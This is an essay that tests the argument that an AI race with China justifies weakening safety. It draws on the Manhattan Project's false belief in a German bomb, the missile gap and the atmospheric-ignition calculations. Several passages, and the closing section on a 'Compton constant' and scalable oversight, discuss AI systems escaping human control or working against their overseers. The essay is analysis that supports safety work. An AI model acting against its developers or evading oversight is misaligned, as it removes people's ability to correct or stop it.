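# The AI Race and the Manhattan Project: Does a Race Justify Weaker Safety?

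## The comparison and the argument built on it

Since late 2024, American officials have compared the competition to build very powerful artificial intelligence (AI) with the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Some people argue from this comparison that the United States must forgo safety measures that slow it down, because a dangerous rival may build such AI first.

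### The wartime project and today's competition

The Manhattan Project ran from 1942 to 1945. The US Army directed it with help from Britain and Canada. Its original purpose was to build an atomic bomb before Nazi Germany did. General Leslie Groves commanded the project, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where scientists designed the weapons. Most of the money went into plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which enriched uranium, and reactors at Hanford, Washington, which made plutonium.

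At its peak the project employed around 130,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were making. It cost about $2 billion at the time, and in its most expensive year it took about 0.4 per cent of American national output. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test. American aircraft dropped one bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and another on Nagasaki on 9 August, killing well over 100,000 people, and Japan announced its surrender within a week. No other country had the weapon for the next four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949.

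A few American firms, usually called frontier companies, build the most capable AI models. The main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and no government runs the competition. Several of these companies openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, and then superintelligence, which would far exceed the best people at it. The Atlantic Council's *US Leadership in the Age of AI* (2026) counted about eighteen new frontier models in eight months. Progress depends heavily on compute, the computing power needed to train, study and run models. The models also write most of the leading companies' code and do a growing share of the research used to develop new models, so one advance can speed up the next.

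The lead in this race is the time a follower needs to match what the leader can do today. Chinese developers are some months behind. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) credited Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with "near-frontier performance", and found no American open-weight alternative that matched them on both price and performance. The committee also concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities that its developers extracted from American models. If that is right, faster progress by the leader also speeds up its followers.

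### What officials have proposed

In mid-2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for a government-led AGI project. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) brought the idea to Congress on 19 November 2024. Its first key recommendation was "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress created the Commission in 2000 to report on the security implications of economic ties with China. All twelve members voted for the report.

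The Commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. This definition combines AGI and superintelligence, although the two might give their owners very different amounts of power. The Commission asked Congress for authority for the executive branch to sign broad multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also asked for a "DX rating" for AI supplies, which is the highest priority in the system that makes American suppliers fill defence orders first. Neither request concerns testing, safeguards or control. The Commission judged that the United States led China in AI models and compute, and that America and its partners had the advantage in advanced chips.

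Two commissioners defended the proposal when Axios (2025) asked them about loss of control, a situation in which AI systems act against their developers' wishes and nobody can stop or correct them. Michael Kuiken acknowledged "risks along the way" but mainly argued about ownership, saying "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." That does not answer the concern about loss of control, because whether Washington or Beijing owns a technology matters much less if the owner cannot control it. Randall Schriver, asked about the retreat from regulation, said that it did not concern him at that point and that he would be more concerned about complacency while "China surged ahead."

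In the last week of February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright, whose department traces its origins to the wartime project, made the comparison a slogan. "This is Manhattan Project 2," he told reporters on the lawn of Oppenheimer's old house, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project 2 is launched*. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Emphasizes Importance of AI Leadership, Nuclear Modernization* (2025) opens with a statement in which he called on the country's best minds to win "the next race: AI". In a newspaper column of the same day, he recalled the fear of a Nazi bomb as "a threat too great to fathom". At Oak Ridge on 28 February, where he appeared with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, he said it was "critical, just like Manhattan Project 1, that the United States wins this race", according to WPLN's *We’re at the start of Manhattan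 Project 2*. Alongside the slogan, Wright called for more energy, above all nuclear power, and closer work between the national laboratories and AI companies, but he did not ask anyone to drop a safety test.

President Trump made the comparison in an executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), places America in "a race for global technology dominance" and calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Its requirements are more modest than its preamble. The Energy Department must join federal scientific data, supercomputers and automated laboratories into one platform, pick at least twenty research challenges, and try to show a first working capability within 270 days. The order provides no funding of its own. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches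 ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), the aim is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, using seventeen national laboratories and roughly 40,000 staff.

Genesis is therefore not the programme the Commission wanted. It applies AI to science, and neither "China" nor "AGI" appears in the order. But seven of its 26 challenges focus on nuclear weapons and national security, according to Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*. One planned use, under the heading of "removing red tape", is safety planning at hazardous weapons facilities. Tri-Valley CAREs, a group critical of the Livermore weapons laboratory, fears that an AI tool could miss a hazard there and leave workers incompletely protected. That is a forecast, but this planned use is the closest Genesis comes to trading safety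 for speed.

The language of contest has continued. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes the two countries as "locked in a contest" over AI that will shape the balance of power for decades. The Commission does now ask for more testing, though of the rival's models. According to the summary in Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), the AI proposals in the Commission's November 2026 report include independent security assessments before Chinese open-weight models are used in critical infrastructure and other sensitive settings.

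### Scale, urgency and warning

According to Gibbons (2026) in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the comparison to nuclear weapons has prevailed over at least fifty other analogies for AI. People use it for different purposes.

Some people who make the comparison want a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. McKenzie (2025), in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*, reports that administration members compared Genesis in size to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. Kuiken cited the same two projects as examples of what government can achieve through contracts with industry. Wanting a large programme is no reason to weaken safety, because a well-funded programme can spend heavily on tests and safeguards.

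The comparison also conveys urgency by implying a rival and a deadline. Wright's phrase "wins this race" does this, as does the Energy Department's post, quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, that AI is the next Manhattan Project and "THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN". Race framing describes AI development as a contest that must be won against a rival, which makes every week of testing look like a week's advantage for that rival.

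The same history also serves as a warning. The Federation of American Scientists, which veterans of the Manhattan Project founded, looks to the nuclear age for lessons about AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). An opinion piece in Common Dreams asks readers to abandon "the illusion that safety lies in outpacing our rivals". Gibbons also criticises the Manhattan framing and wants the government to have space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI.

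A day after the Commission's 2024 report, the president of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, warned that "an AGI race is a suicide race" (Tegmark, 2024, *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*). Tegmark argues that a system better than people at general thinking would also be better at AI research, and could therefore improve itself very quickly. Nobody has a reliable way to control such a system or align its goals with human ones. A race leaves no time to find one and rewards whoever hands over decisions to the machine soonest. In Tegmark's view, the "almost inevitable" result is an intelligence that no country controls, not even the one that wins the race. Tegmark wants the United States to build "Tool AI" for industry, science and defence instead.

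The first step has become easier to accept now that models do part of AI research. "Almost inevitable" is harder to defend. Tegmark supports it with a warning from leading researchers and company heads that AGI *could* cause human extinction, but that warning does not establish that it nearly always would. The case against haste doesn't require so strong a claim, though. If the chance of losing control is merely substantial, and racing raises it, then a decision about whether to race should include the added danger. Neither the Commission's recommendation nor Kuiken's answer accounts for it.

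### The race argument

A country can compete in AI without weakening safety. It can build power stations, recruit scientists, restrict chip exports and guard its models against theft. The race argument makes a narrower claim, that the rivalry justifies weakened safety: fewer or shorter tests, safeguards, commitments or legal duties than a developer or state would keep if it had no rival. None of the official texts above lays this argument out in full. Put together from its parts, it has five premises:

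1. There is a race. A rival is trying to build the same thing and could get there first.
2. The prize is decisive.
3. The rival's victory would be worse than the danger that weakened safety adds.
4. Cutting safety raises the chance of winning.
5. No agreement can end the race.

The conclusion needs all five premises. Without premise 1, there is no rival to beat. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters in a story carried by ThePrint that "China is racing towards AGI", but a country can invest heavily in AI for its factories and army without racing to build superintelligence. The relevant evidence is China's plans and spending, and measurements of the American lead. The wartime record also matters because the Manhattan Project's founders, too, believed they were in a race, against a German bomb programme they could not see clearly.

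Premise 2 concerns what is lost by coming second. In its strong, winner-takes-all form, it holds that whoever first builds AGI or superintelligence gains and keeps a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on every rival. The Commission made the weaker claim that a lead in key technologies will "tip the balance of power". Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a decisive military advantage would require a sudden leap in capability and a way to defeat other countries' nuclear deterrents. If the gains come gradually, a rival a few months behind can keep rough parity, so the leader could spend a few months on testing without falling decisively behind. Technical forecasts and historians' work on what the United States gained from its four-year atomic monopoly are both relevant to this premise.

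Premise 3 makes the argument quantitative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that skipping a set of tests raises the American chance of winning by five percentage points and the chance of a catastrophic loss of control by two. Skipping them then makes sense only if a Chinese victory would be more than two-fifths as bad as the catastrophe. Kuiken's preference for American democracy bears on how bad a Chinese victory would be. The comparison also requires estimates of how likely loss of control is and how much haste adds to that likelihood, and the Manhattan Project is a case in which scientists had to judge a possible catastrophe under a deadline.

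Officials seldom argue for premise 4, perhaps because it sounds obvious. It can fail if the tests take little time compared with the lead, if an accident would cause a longer delay than the tests, or if the rival responds by cutting its own safety work, which leaves neither side further ahead and both in more danger. Formal models of races show the conditions under which the premise holds. Measurements of the effects of a delay, and the conduct of companies that have already cut safeguards, show whether those conditions are met.

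The argument needs premise 5 because, if an agreement could end the race, cutting safety would mean giving up a better option. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission offered some support for the premise. In 2023 the two governments agreed to limited cooperation on AI and other subjects, but in the Commission's judgement China kept working against American policy and did not change its own behaviour. Whether an agreement could work depends largely on what kind of contest this is. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained, and races only because it fears the other will. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence presents a trust dilemma, because a race would endanger even the state that won it. If they are right,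 the obstacle is verification, meaning each side's ability to check what the other is doing, and the history of arms control is evidence on whether states can manage it.

The competitors' behaviour is also evidence. In 2026 the heads of the main frontier companies called for pacing, which means deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than possible so that safety work can keep up. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, takes this as a sign of real alarm, since industries do not typically lobby for their own regulation. A less trusting explanation is regulatory capture, in which companies shape their own regulation to benefit themselves. The same suspicion applies to companies that invoke China when they ask for lighter rules.

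## Whether the Manhattan Project was a race

The founders of the Manhattan Project believed that Germany was trying to build an atomic bomb and might finish first. German scientists were studying the problem, but from 1942 at the latest, Germany was not making a serious attempt to build the weapon.

### What the Allies believed, and on what evidence

Two German chemists, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, discovered nuclear fission in the winter of 1938–39 with the help of Lise Meitner, an exiled Austrian physicist. A neutron can split a uranium nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Physicists soon saw that such a chain reaction might power a machine or a bomb. Some who had fled Hitler for Britain and America were the most alarmed, because the discovery had come from Berlin. One of them, the Hungarian Leo Szilard, worked with Albert Einstein on a warning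 to President Roosevelt.

Einstein (1939) was cautious in *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, calling a chain reaction almost certain in the near future but a bomb "much less certain". His evidence about Germany was that it had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized, and that the son of a senior German official worked at a Berlin institute that was repeating American experiments. He asked for a go-between and some money for university laboratories, and Roosevelt set up a small committee to coordinate research. The historian Alex Wellerstein, interviewed by Grace (2014) in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, doubts that the letter affected when the bomb was built at all. By about 1941 the Americans had concluded that a bomb was probably too difficult to be worth the effort in this war.

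A British report changed their minds. The MAUD Committee, a group of scientists advising the British government, judged that about 25 pounds of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most readily, would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT, and that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. The *MAUD Committee Report* (1941), reproduced by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, contains little about Germany. The committee was concerned that the Germans had gone to great trouble to obtain heavy water, though it no longer expected heavy water to be of much use for a weapon. It was also concerned that its own line of work would occur to "any capable physicist".

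In 1941, the committee also gave a reason for building the bomb that did not depend on the threat of a German one. It argued that the effort would not be wasted even if the war ended before the bomb was ready, since no nation would want to be "caught without a weapon of such decisive possibilities".

Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, took the British findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. His colleague James Conant had already concluded in September that "we must do it first", as quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor brought the United States into the war two months after Bush's meeting.

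On 9 March 1942, Bush (1942) wrote in *Bush-FDR Letter*, "We may be engaged in a race toward realization," but he had no indication of how far the enemy had got and had taken "no definite steps toward finding out". Two days later Roosevelt (1942) replied in *Roosevelt's Memo to Bush* that time was "very much of the essence", pressing for speed before his adviser had tried to confirm that there was a race.

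American fears peaked that summer. In June the physicist Arthur Compton, who led the bomb research at Chicago, wrote to Bush that German atomic bombs might fall on America in 1943, a year before the American ones were due. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?*, points out that Compton had no access to intelligence about Germany. He reasoned from American progress that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew and had started sooner, they must be ahead. Wellerstein thinks the fear was genuine but notes that it also served Compton's aim of getting a faster programme. He had one by late 1942, when the Army was in charge and the United States had committed itself to production.

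### Why Germany held back

In the same months, Germany was moving away from building a bomb. As Walker (2024) recounts in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, German research had low priority while the army was winning quickly. When the invasion of the Soviet Union stalled in late 1941, Army Ordnance, the weapons office in charge, reviewed the research, concluded that Germany could not make atomic bombs in time to influence the war, and handed the project to a civilian research council. The scientists now risked losing their exemption from service at the front, so they began to "sell" their research. They stressed how powerful an atomic bomb would be and warned that the Americans, with far greater resources, were apparently working on one, but they did not promise to build one themselves.

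The text of one of these talks survives as *A Lecture on Bomb Physics*. On 26 February 1942 Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the project, told senior officials that pure uranium-235 would be an explosive of "unimaginable force", and that a working reactor would produce a second such explosive, the element now called plutonium. He added that American research seemed to be moving in the same direction. Like Compton in his memo four months later, Heisenberg was citing a rival whose progress he could not see, and this helped to keep the work going on both sides.

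Albert Speer, the armaments minister, heard Heisenberg speak in June and afterwards supported the work generously, but only as research. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) cites an estimate of 10 million marks for the entire wartime nuclear programme. Germany spent about 2 billion marks, two hundred times as much, on the V-2 rocket.

Historians still disagree about how close the two sides were before 1942. In a summary for the Deutsches Museum, Walker calls the German and American projects comparable, with similar results, until the summer of 1942. The physicist Cameron Reed rejects this in *Mark Walker, Hitler’s Atomic Bomb* (2025), his review of Walker's book. British and American scientists had already analysed how much uranium a bomb needs, its likely yield and how to trigger it, and Reed finds "no equivalence" between this work and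 what the Germans understood. Popp and colleagues, including Reed, go further and say that a German bomb programme did not fail, because it "was never started".

Part of the dispute is over how large the Germans thought the critical mass was, meaning the smallest amount of material that will explode. The historian Paul Lawrence Rose, in a letter to The New York Review of Books, holds that Heisenberg calculated it in 1940 as tons of uranium-235, which would have made a bomb look hopeless. But German Army Ordnance put it at 10 to 100 kilograms in 1942. Wellerstein (2016), in *Historical thoughts on Michael Frayn’s Copenhagen*, calls that estimate "spot-on", and Compton's committee had given a similar range of 2 to 100 kilograms. A simple physics error is therefore unlikely to explain the German decision. Whoever is right about the scientists, none of these historians describes a German effort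 to produce bombs on an industrial scale.

Popp and colleagues used the costs of the Manhattan Project to assess whether Germany could have made a bomb if it had tried. A uranium bomb was out of reach. The American one consumed about two-thirds of the project's money and labour, and the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge used nearly 1 per cent of the electricity generated in the United States, which produced about three times as much electricity as Germany. Plutonium was cheaper. With a coordinated and aggressive programme begun by about mid-1940, Germany might have had a few plutonium bombs in 1944, though even then the chance was small. The German bomb that the Allies feared was therefore technically conceivable, but Germany would have had to decide to build it two years before it made its actual decision.

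People who warn against an AI race often tell a simpler version of this story, in which Hitler decided against a bomb in June 1942 because it would take too long, Germany lacked the materials and labour, and Heisenberg could not rule out that fission would set fire to the atmosphere. There is good evidence for the first two reasons. It is doubtful that Hitler made a single decision, since the Army's review and the transfer of the project came first. The claim about fire is weaker still, and goes back to Speer's memoir, which Yiu (2020) quotes in *The fear of setting the planet on fire with a nuclear weapon*. Speer recalled that Heisenberg gave no final answer when asked whether a chain reaction could be controlled with certainty, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the thought of the earth as a glowing star.

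That is a minister's recollection of Hitler's mood, published long after the war, and it doesn't give the reasons for any decision. It also fits poorly with Heisenberg's February lecture, in which he told officials that a reactor would settle by itself at a steady temperature. Reed's list of causes for the German failure includes low priority, scarce resources, poor coordination, infighting, Allied operations and the worsening war, but not fear of a runaway reaction. If true, the story would give the AI debate a precedent for a government giving up a decisive weapon out of fear of an accident, but the German case doesn't supply one.

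Wellerstein adds two causes that bear more directly on racing. German scientists were afraid of promising too much, and they did not fear an Allied bomb the way the Allies feared a German one. He also asks why the Americans went ahead, since he considers theirs the unusual choice. The Americans "barely pulled it off", and a delay of a few months would have left them without a bomb to use in the war.

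### How the Allies learned the truth

General Groves did not appoint his own intelligence group until late 1943. By the end of that year the British had concluded that the German work was making no real progress. They could easily follow Heisenberg's movements, and they saw no sign of industrial plants on the scale a bomb would require. They passed this on to the Americans.

Groves agreed in January 1944 that a German atomic attack was unlikely, but he wrote that he could not accept this as a final conclusion as long as "definite possibilities" remained that it was wrong. His difficulty was real, because spies who find no bomb project may have missed it. But almost no evidence could have met his standard of proof before Germany's defeat. Wellerstein remarks that the prospect of a German bomb was so unacceptable that it could justify nearly anything.

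The politicians changed their language sooner. In February 1944 Secretary of War Henry Stimson told a few members of Congress that "we are probably in a race with the enemy". In June he justified the money already spent by telling some of the same men that the United States *had been* in a serious race early in the effort.

Firmer proof came from the Alsos mission, a unit of soldiers and scientists that Groves sent into Europe behind the advancing armies. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, examined captured papers and laboratories, questioned scientists and had river water tested for radioactivity. In late November 1944 he concluded that the Germans had no bomb and were unlikely to get one soon. Groves seems not to have been fully convinced until Alsos had seized the German materials and scientists in the spring of 1945.

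In July 1945 the British detained ten of those scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house with microphones hidden in the walls. The recordings captured their disbelief at the news of Hiroshima. Heisenberg asked whether the announcement had mentioned uranium, according to the passage of Walker's book quoted in StrategyPage's *Book Review*. Walker explains in the museum summary that Goudsmit had led Heisenberg to think the Americans had not worked on uranium during the war, so the prisoners had expected the Allies to value their research. After the news, they began to argue about whether they could have built a bomb and whether they would have wanted to.

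The later claim that the German scientists had held back on principle grew out of these conversations. Wellerstein finds no proof of it, and very few historians accept it. The recordings are better evidence that the German scientists suspected the Americans were doing research but did not know they had built an industry to produce the bomb. The American scientists, meanwhile, had feared a German programme that did not exist.

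### The programme without its rival

The project's target had been shifting towards Japan well before Goudsmit reported. In June 1943, Bush told Roosevelt that the programme's emphasis would change if they were thinking of using the bomb on Japan rather than Germany. Wellerstein describes the change as gradual. A programme begun to deter a German bomb became one to build a bomb for first use against a country that did not have one. Many of the scientists had not expected this. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, told Makhijani that they had never worried about a Japanese bomb.

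By 23 April 1945, two weeks before Germany surrendered, Groves (1945) could explain the bomb's purpose in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* without mentioning a rival bomb. He wrote that the weapon should help to win "the present war more quickly" and save American lives, and that the country's future would be much safer if it kept its lead in atomic weapons. Keeping that lead was a goal with no natural end, and it resembles the reason the MAUD Committee had given four years earlier.

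Rotblat was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos when the German threat faded. By his own account, he was shocked in March 1944 to hear Groves say over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. He also saw how long the work was taking even with American resources, and inferred that Germany could not be close to a bomb. When he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had given up on building one, "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be", he wrote in *Rotblat Account*. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve, under orders not to discuss his reasons with anyone.

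The story may be slightly too simple. Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown argues that he was also pushed out, as Wellerstein (2012) reports in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*. Groves was worried about French scientists on the project who wanted to go home to a Communist colleague, and the head of the British team had an interest in removing non-British members such as Rotblat, who had kept his Polish nationality. This doesn't change Rotblat's account of those who stayed, which is more useful. The most common reason they gave him was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let somebody else decide.

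Szilard, who had done as much as anyone to raise the alarm about Germany, tried to limit the use of the bomb. In July 1945 he and 69 other scientists petitioned President Truman. They recalled that the work had begun as a defence against a German bomb and asked him not to use the weapon on Japan unless Japan had been told the terms of surrender and had refused them. They also warned that if rival powers held such weapons without any control, American cities would live in "continuous danger of sudden annihilation". The petition did not reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima.

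The Manhattan Project was hurried at first because of the race with Germany, but the hurry continued after that race turned out to be over. Momentum was only part of the reason. The United States was still taking heavy casualties in the war against Japan, and officials had reason to finish a weapon that might end it. Someone who accepts weaker safety today because a rival is close should therefore ask what evidence would be enough to restore stronger safety, and who would be obliged to act on it.

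### The missile gap and errors in the other direction

The United States made a similar mistake in the late 1950s. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. In November the Gaither Report, a study for President Eisenhower, warned of a "missile gap". The Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961, and perhaps as early as 1959 if they rushed. That many could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground.

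Daniel Ellsberg worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, and believed he was helping to prevent a Soviet surprise attack. His memoir *The Doomsday Machine* describes a secret 1961 estimate that the Soviets had four missiles, all at one site. The United States had about forty. Khrushchev had been bluffing when he boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages". Ellsberg concluded that the Soviets could have built many more in those years but had chosen not to, so the Americans had misjudged their aims as well as their arsenal.

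In 1942 the Americans had almost no intelligence about Germany, but in 1958 they had a great deal about the Soviet Union, much of it highly classified, and were still wrong. Ellsberg thought his access to this intelligence had misled him, because its secrecy made an illusion seem authoritative. Soviet boasts made the error worse. In an AI race, therefore, more information about a rival is not enough if most of it is claims the rival wants people to believe.

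Governments have also underestimated their rivals. After 1945 some American estimates put a Soviet atomic bomb about a decade away. The Soviet Union built one in four years, with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project. German officials made the same kind of error in 1942, when they thought it extremely unlikely that the Americans or anyone else would build a bomb during the war. A German reader of this history might well conclude that states should take reports of a race more seriously.

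These few cases show that able and well-placed people can be sure of a race that isn't happening and act on that belief for years, but not how often this happens. The German bomb and the missile gap are famous because the fear was wrong, and people don't usually write cautionary essays about the times when a rival really was building what the analysts said. To estimate how reliable such claims are, one would need a list of them drawn up without knowing how each turned out, and the cases here were not chosen that way. Whether China is racing towards AGI has to be settled with evidence about China, not with these cases.

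How much harm the errors did is also uncertain. Critics of the wartime race argue that without the fear of Germany the bomb might have come years later, perhaps after Stalin's death in 1953, when the chances of international control might have been better. This is possible, but the MAUD Committee wanted a bomb even if the war ended first, and several countries knew the basic physics. Some government would therefore probably have built one before long, though how soon is guesswork.

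### Whether the fear was reasonable

The best defense of the Manhattan Project is that its belief in a race with Germany was reasonable, even if mistaken. Germans had discovered fission, Germany had excellent physicists and access to uranium, and its government was overrunning Europe. Nobody in the West could rule out a German bomb in 1942. Wellerstein calls the popular story of a "true race for the bomb" insidious because it covers up the moral questions on the American side, but he grants that the fears were arguably not unwarranted up to that year. A Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been so dangerous that even a modest chance of one was a strong reason to start the project.

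I find no good answer to this as a defence of the decision to build.

It is a weaker defence of cutting safety, because a lower probability of a race reduces the expected benefit of skipping tests but not the added danger. In the invented example used earlier, skipping a set of tests adds five percentage points to the chance of winning and two to the chance of catastrophe. If there is only a 40 per cent chance that the rival is racing, the expected gain falls from five points to two, while the added danger stays at two. The rival's victory would then have to be at least as bad as the catastrophe to justify skipping the tests, rather than at least two-fifths as bad.

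A reasonable fear also creates a duty to check whether it is true. Bush had taken no steps to learn about the German programme by March 1942, and Groves did not appoint his intelligence group until late 1943, after the United States had begun building its plants. In June 1942 the American fear was a fair but uninformed guess. By the end of 1943, eighteen months before the first atomic test, the British had good evidence against it.

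## How the Manhattan Project handled danger under its deadline

The Manhattan Project's scientists calculated whether a bomb might set fire to the air, the worst danger they could think of, and were confident before the first test that it would not. The project was less careful with radiation, which harmed its own staff, hospital patients and people living near the test site. In at least two cases, extra caution protected the schedule.

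### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss how to design an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, was already thinking about a stronger weapon, in which the heat of a fission bomb would make light atomic nuclei fuse and release more energy. He then asked what that heat would do to the air. Nearly four-fifths of the atmosphere is nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei can also fuse and release energy. If the reaction in one patch of air heated the next patch enough to make it react too, the reaction might spread around the world.

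Oppenheimer was alarmed and took a train to Michigan to tell Arthur Compton, who was on holiday there. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) dates the journey to the summer of 1942. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* puts it a year later, which fits badly with what the other participants remembered. Meanwhile, Hans Bethe, who would lead the theoretical division at Los Alamos, worked on the problem in Berkeley. In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". He thought his conclusion quickly convinced Teller, and Oppenheimer too when he returned.

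The calculation compares heat gained with heat lost. Nitrogen nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse only at temperatures high enough to make them collide at enormous speed. Each fusion releases energy, but the hot nuclei pass some of it to the electrons around them, which give it off as X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes instead of heating the air nearby. The fire can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than the electrons radiate it away.

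Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in LA-602, a secret Los Alamos report of August 1946. Their "safety factor" was the rate of energy loss divided by the rate of energy gain. If it is above one, the reaction dies out. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger. In one version of the calculation they assumed that every collision caused fusion, and throughout they assumed that each fusion released the largest plausible amount of energy. Even so, they wrote in the abstract, which Yiu quotes, that "the energy losses to radiation always overcompensate the gains".

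The safety factor shrinks as the air gets hotter. At around a hundred billion degrees it reaches its lowest value, only about 1.6, but a bomb heats the air to just a few million degrees. By the report's reasoning, heating a large enough ball of air to the dangerous temperature would take the complete fission of roughly a million kilograms of material, even if no energy were wasted. The bomb in the first test, Trinity, fissioned about one kilogram.

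Kent (2003) points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that the report, which came out thirteen months after Trinity, left open a "distant" chance that the reaction could spread in some more complicated way. Konopinski and his co-authors asked for further work because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis. Bethe insisted that the answer was "absolutely clear" before the test. The measurements came in the early 1950s, when far larger hydrogen bombs had revived the worry and Oak Ridge built an accelerator to find out how often such nuclei fuse. According to Wiescher and Langanke, fusion proved less likely than Teller's team had assumed.

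Testing the bomb before measuring this was probably not reckless, because the scientists had used a pessimistic guess for the missing number and their calculation still showed the fire going out. A pessimistic guess gives stronger protection than a best estimate. In 1954 American weapon designers expected a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. A worst-case calculation can allow for errors of that size in its inputs, but not for a process that nobody has thought of.

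The people at Trinity differed in how much they trusted the result. Enrico Fermi, who had built the first reactor, offered bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. Bethe took this as a joke to relieve the tension. When the flash lasted longer than James Conant had expected, his first thought was that the atmosphere had caught fire. Bethe was worried about whether the initiator, a component he had helped design, would work.

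### Compton's "three in a million"

In the popular version of this story, the scientists knew there was a small chance of destroying the world and went ahead anyway. This version comes largely from a 1959 article in *The American Weekly* by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. She quoted him as saying it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. She also reported that he had set a limit on the acceptable chance of catastrophe, and that the calculations had come out slightly below it.

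Later writers disagree about what the limit was. Kent gives three in a million and Horgan one in three million. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025), a paper on AI control that Tegmark co-wrote, gives three in 100,000 and calls the story apocryphal. The largest figure is ninety times the smallest.

Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and that ignition was impossible rather than improbable. Some or all of the interview may never have taken place, according to Nautilus, since many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. But Kent infers that Compton did give the figure, because Compton apparently never corrected the article, although it made him look as if he had gambled with humanity's future. In 2000 Kent asked Bethe about it through an intermediary, and Bethe suggested that Compton had made the figure up "off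 the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

Compton may well have said something like this, but it is very unlikely that anyone calculated the figure. LA-602 compares two rates of energy flow and contains neither a probability nor anything from which to derive one. The figure is therefore poor evidence of the risk the project ran, though better evidence of the risk one of its leaders thought acceptable, at least in hindsight.

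That was a large risk by peacetime standards. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, without counting future generations. Kent compared catastrophe risks with the rules that protect the public from radiation, and concluded that consistency with those rules would require a risk of at most about one in a million billion per year, even on assumptions very tolerant of risk. Kent was writing about particle colliders, which can wait, and someone who feared a Nazi bomb had much more to lose from delay. Still, in the remark attributed to him, Compton ranked extinction as worse than a Nazi victory, which is the comparison that premise 3 of the race argument requires.

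Kent also recommends agreeing on acceptable risks in advance and bringing in experts who have no stake in the experiment. The Manhattan Project did neither. The physicists building the bomb identified, assessed and dismissed the danger themselves, and Ellsberg found no evidence that they ever raised it with civilian leaders. They were right about the physics, but nobody outside the project could have caught a mistake.

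### A "Compton constant" for AI

Engels and colleagues want AI developers to have a figure like Compton's, but backed by a real calculation. They define the Compton constant as the probability that a superintelligent AI escapes human control. They start from scalable oversight, a family of methods in which a weaker, trusted AI system supervises a stronger one that might be working against it.

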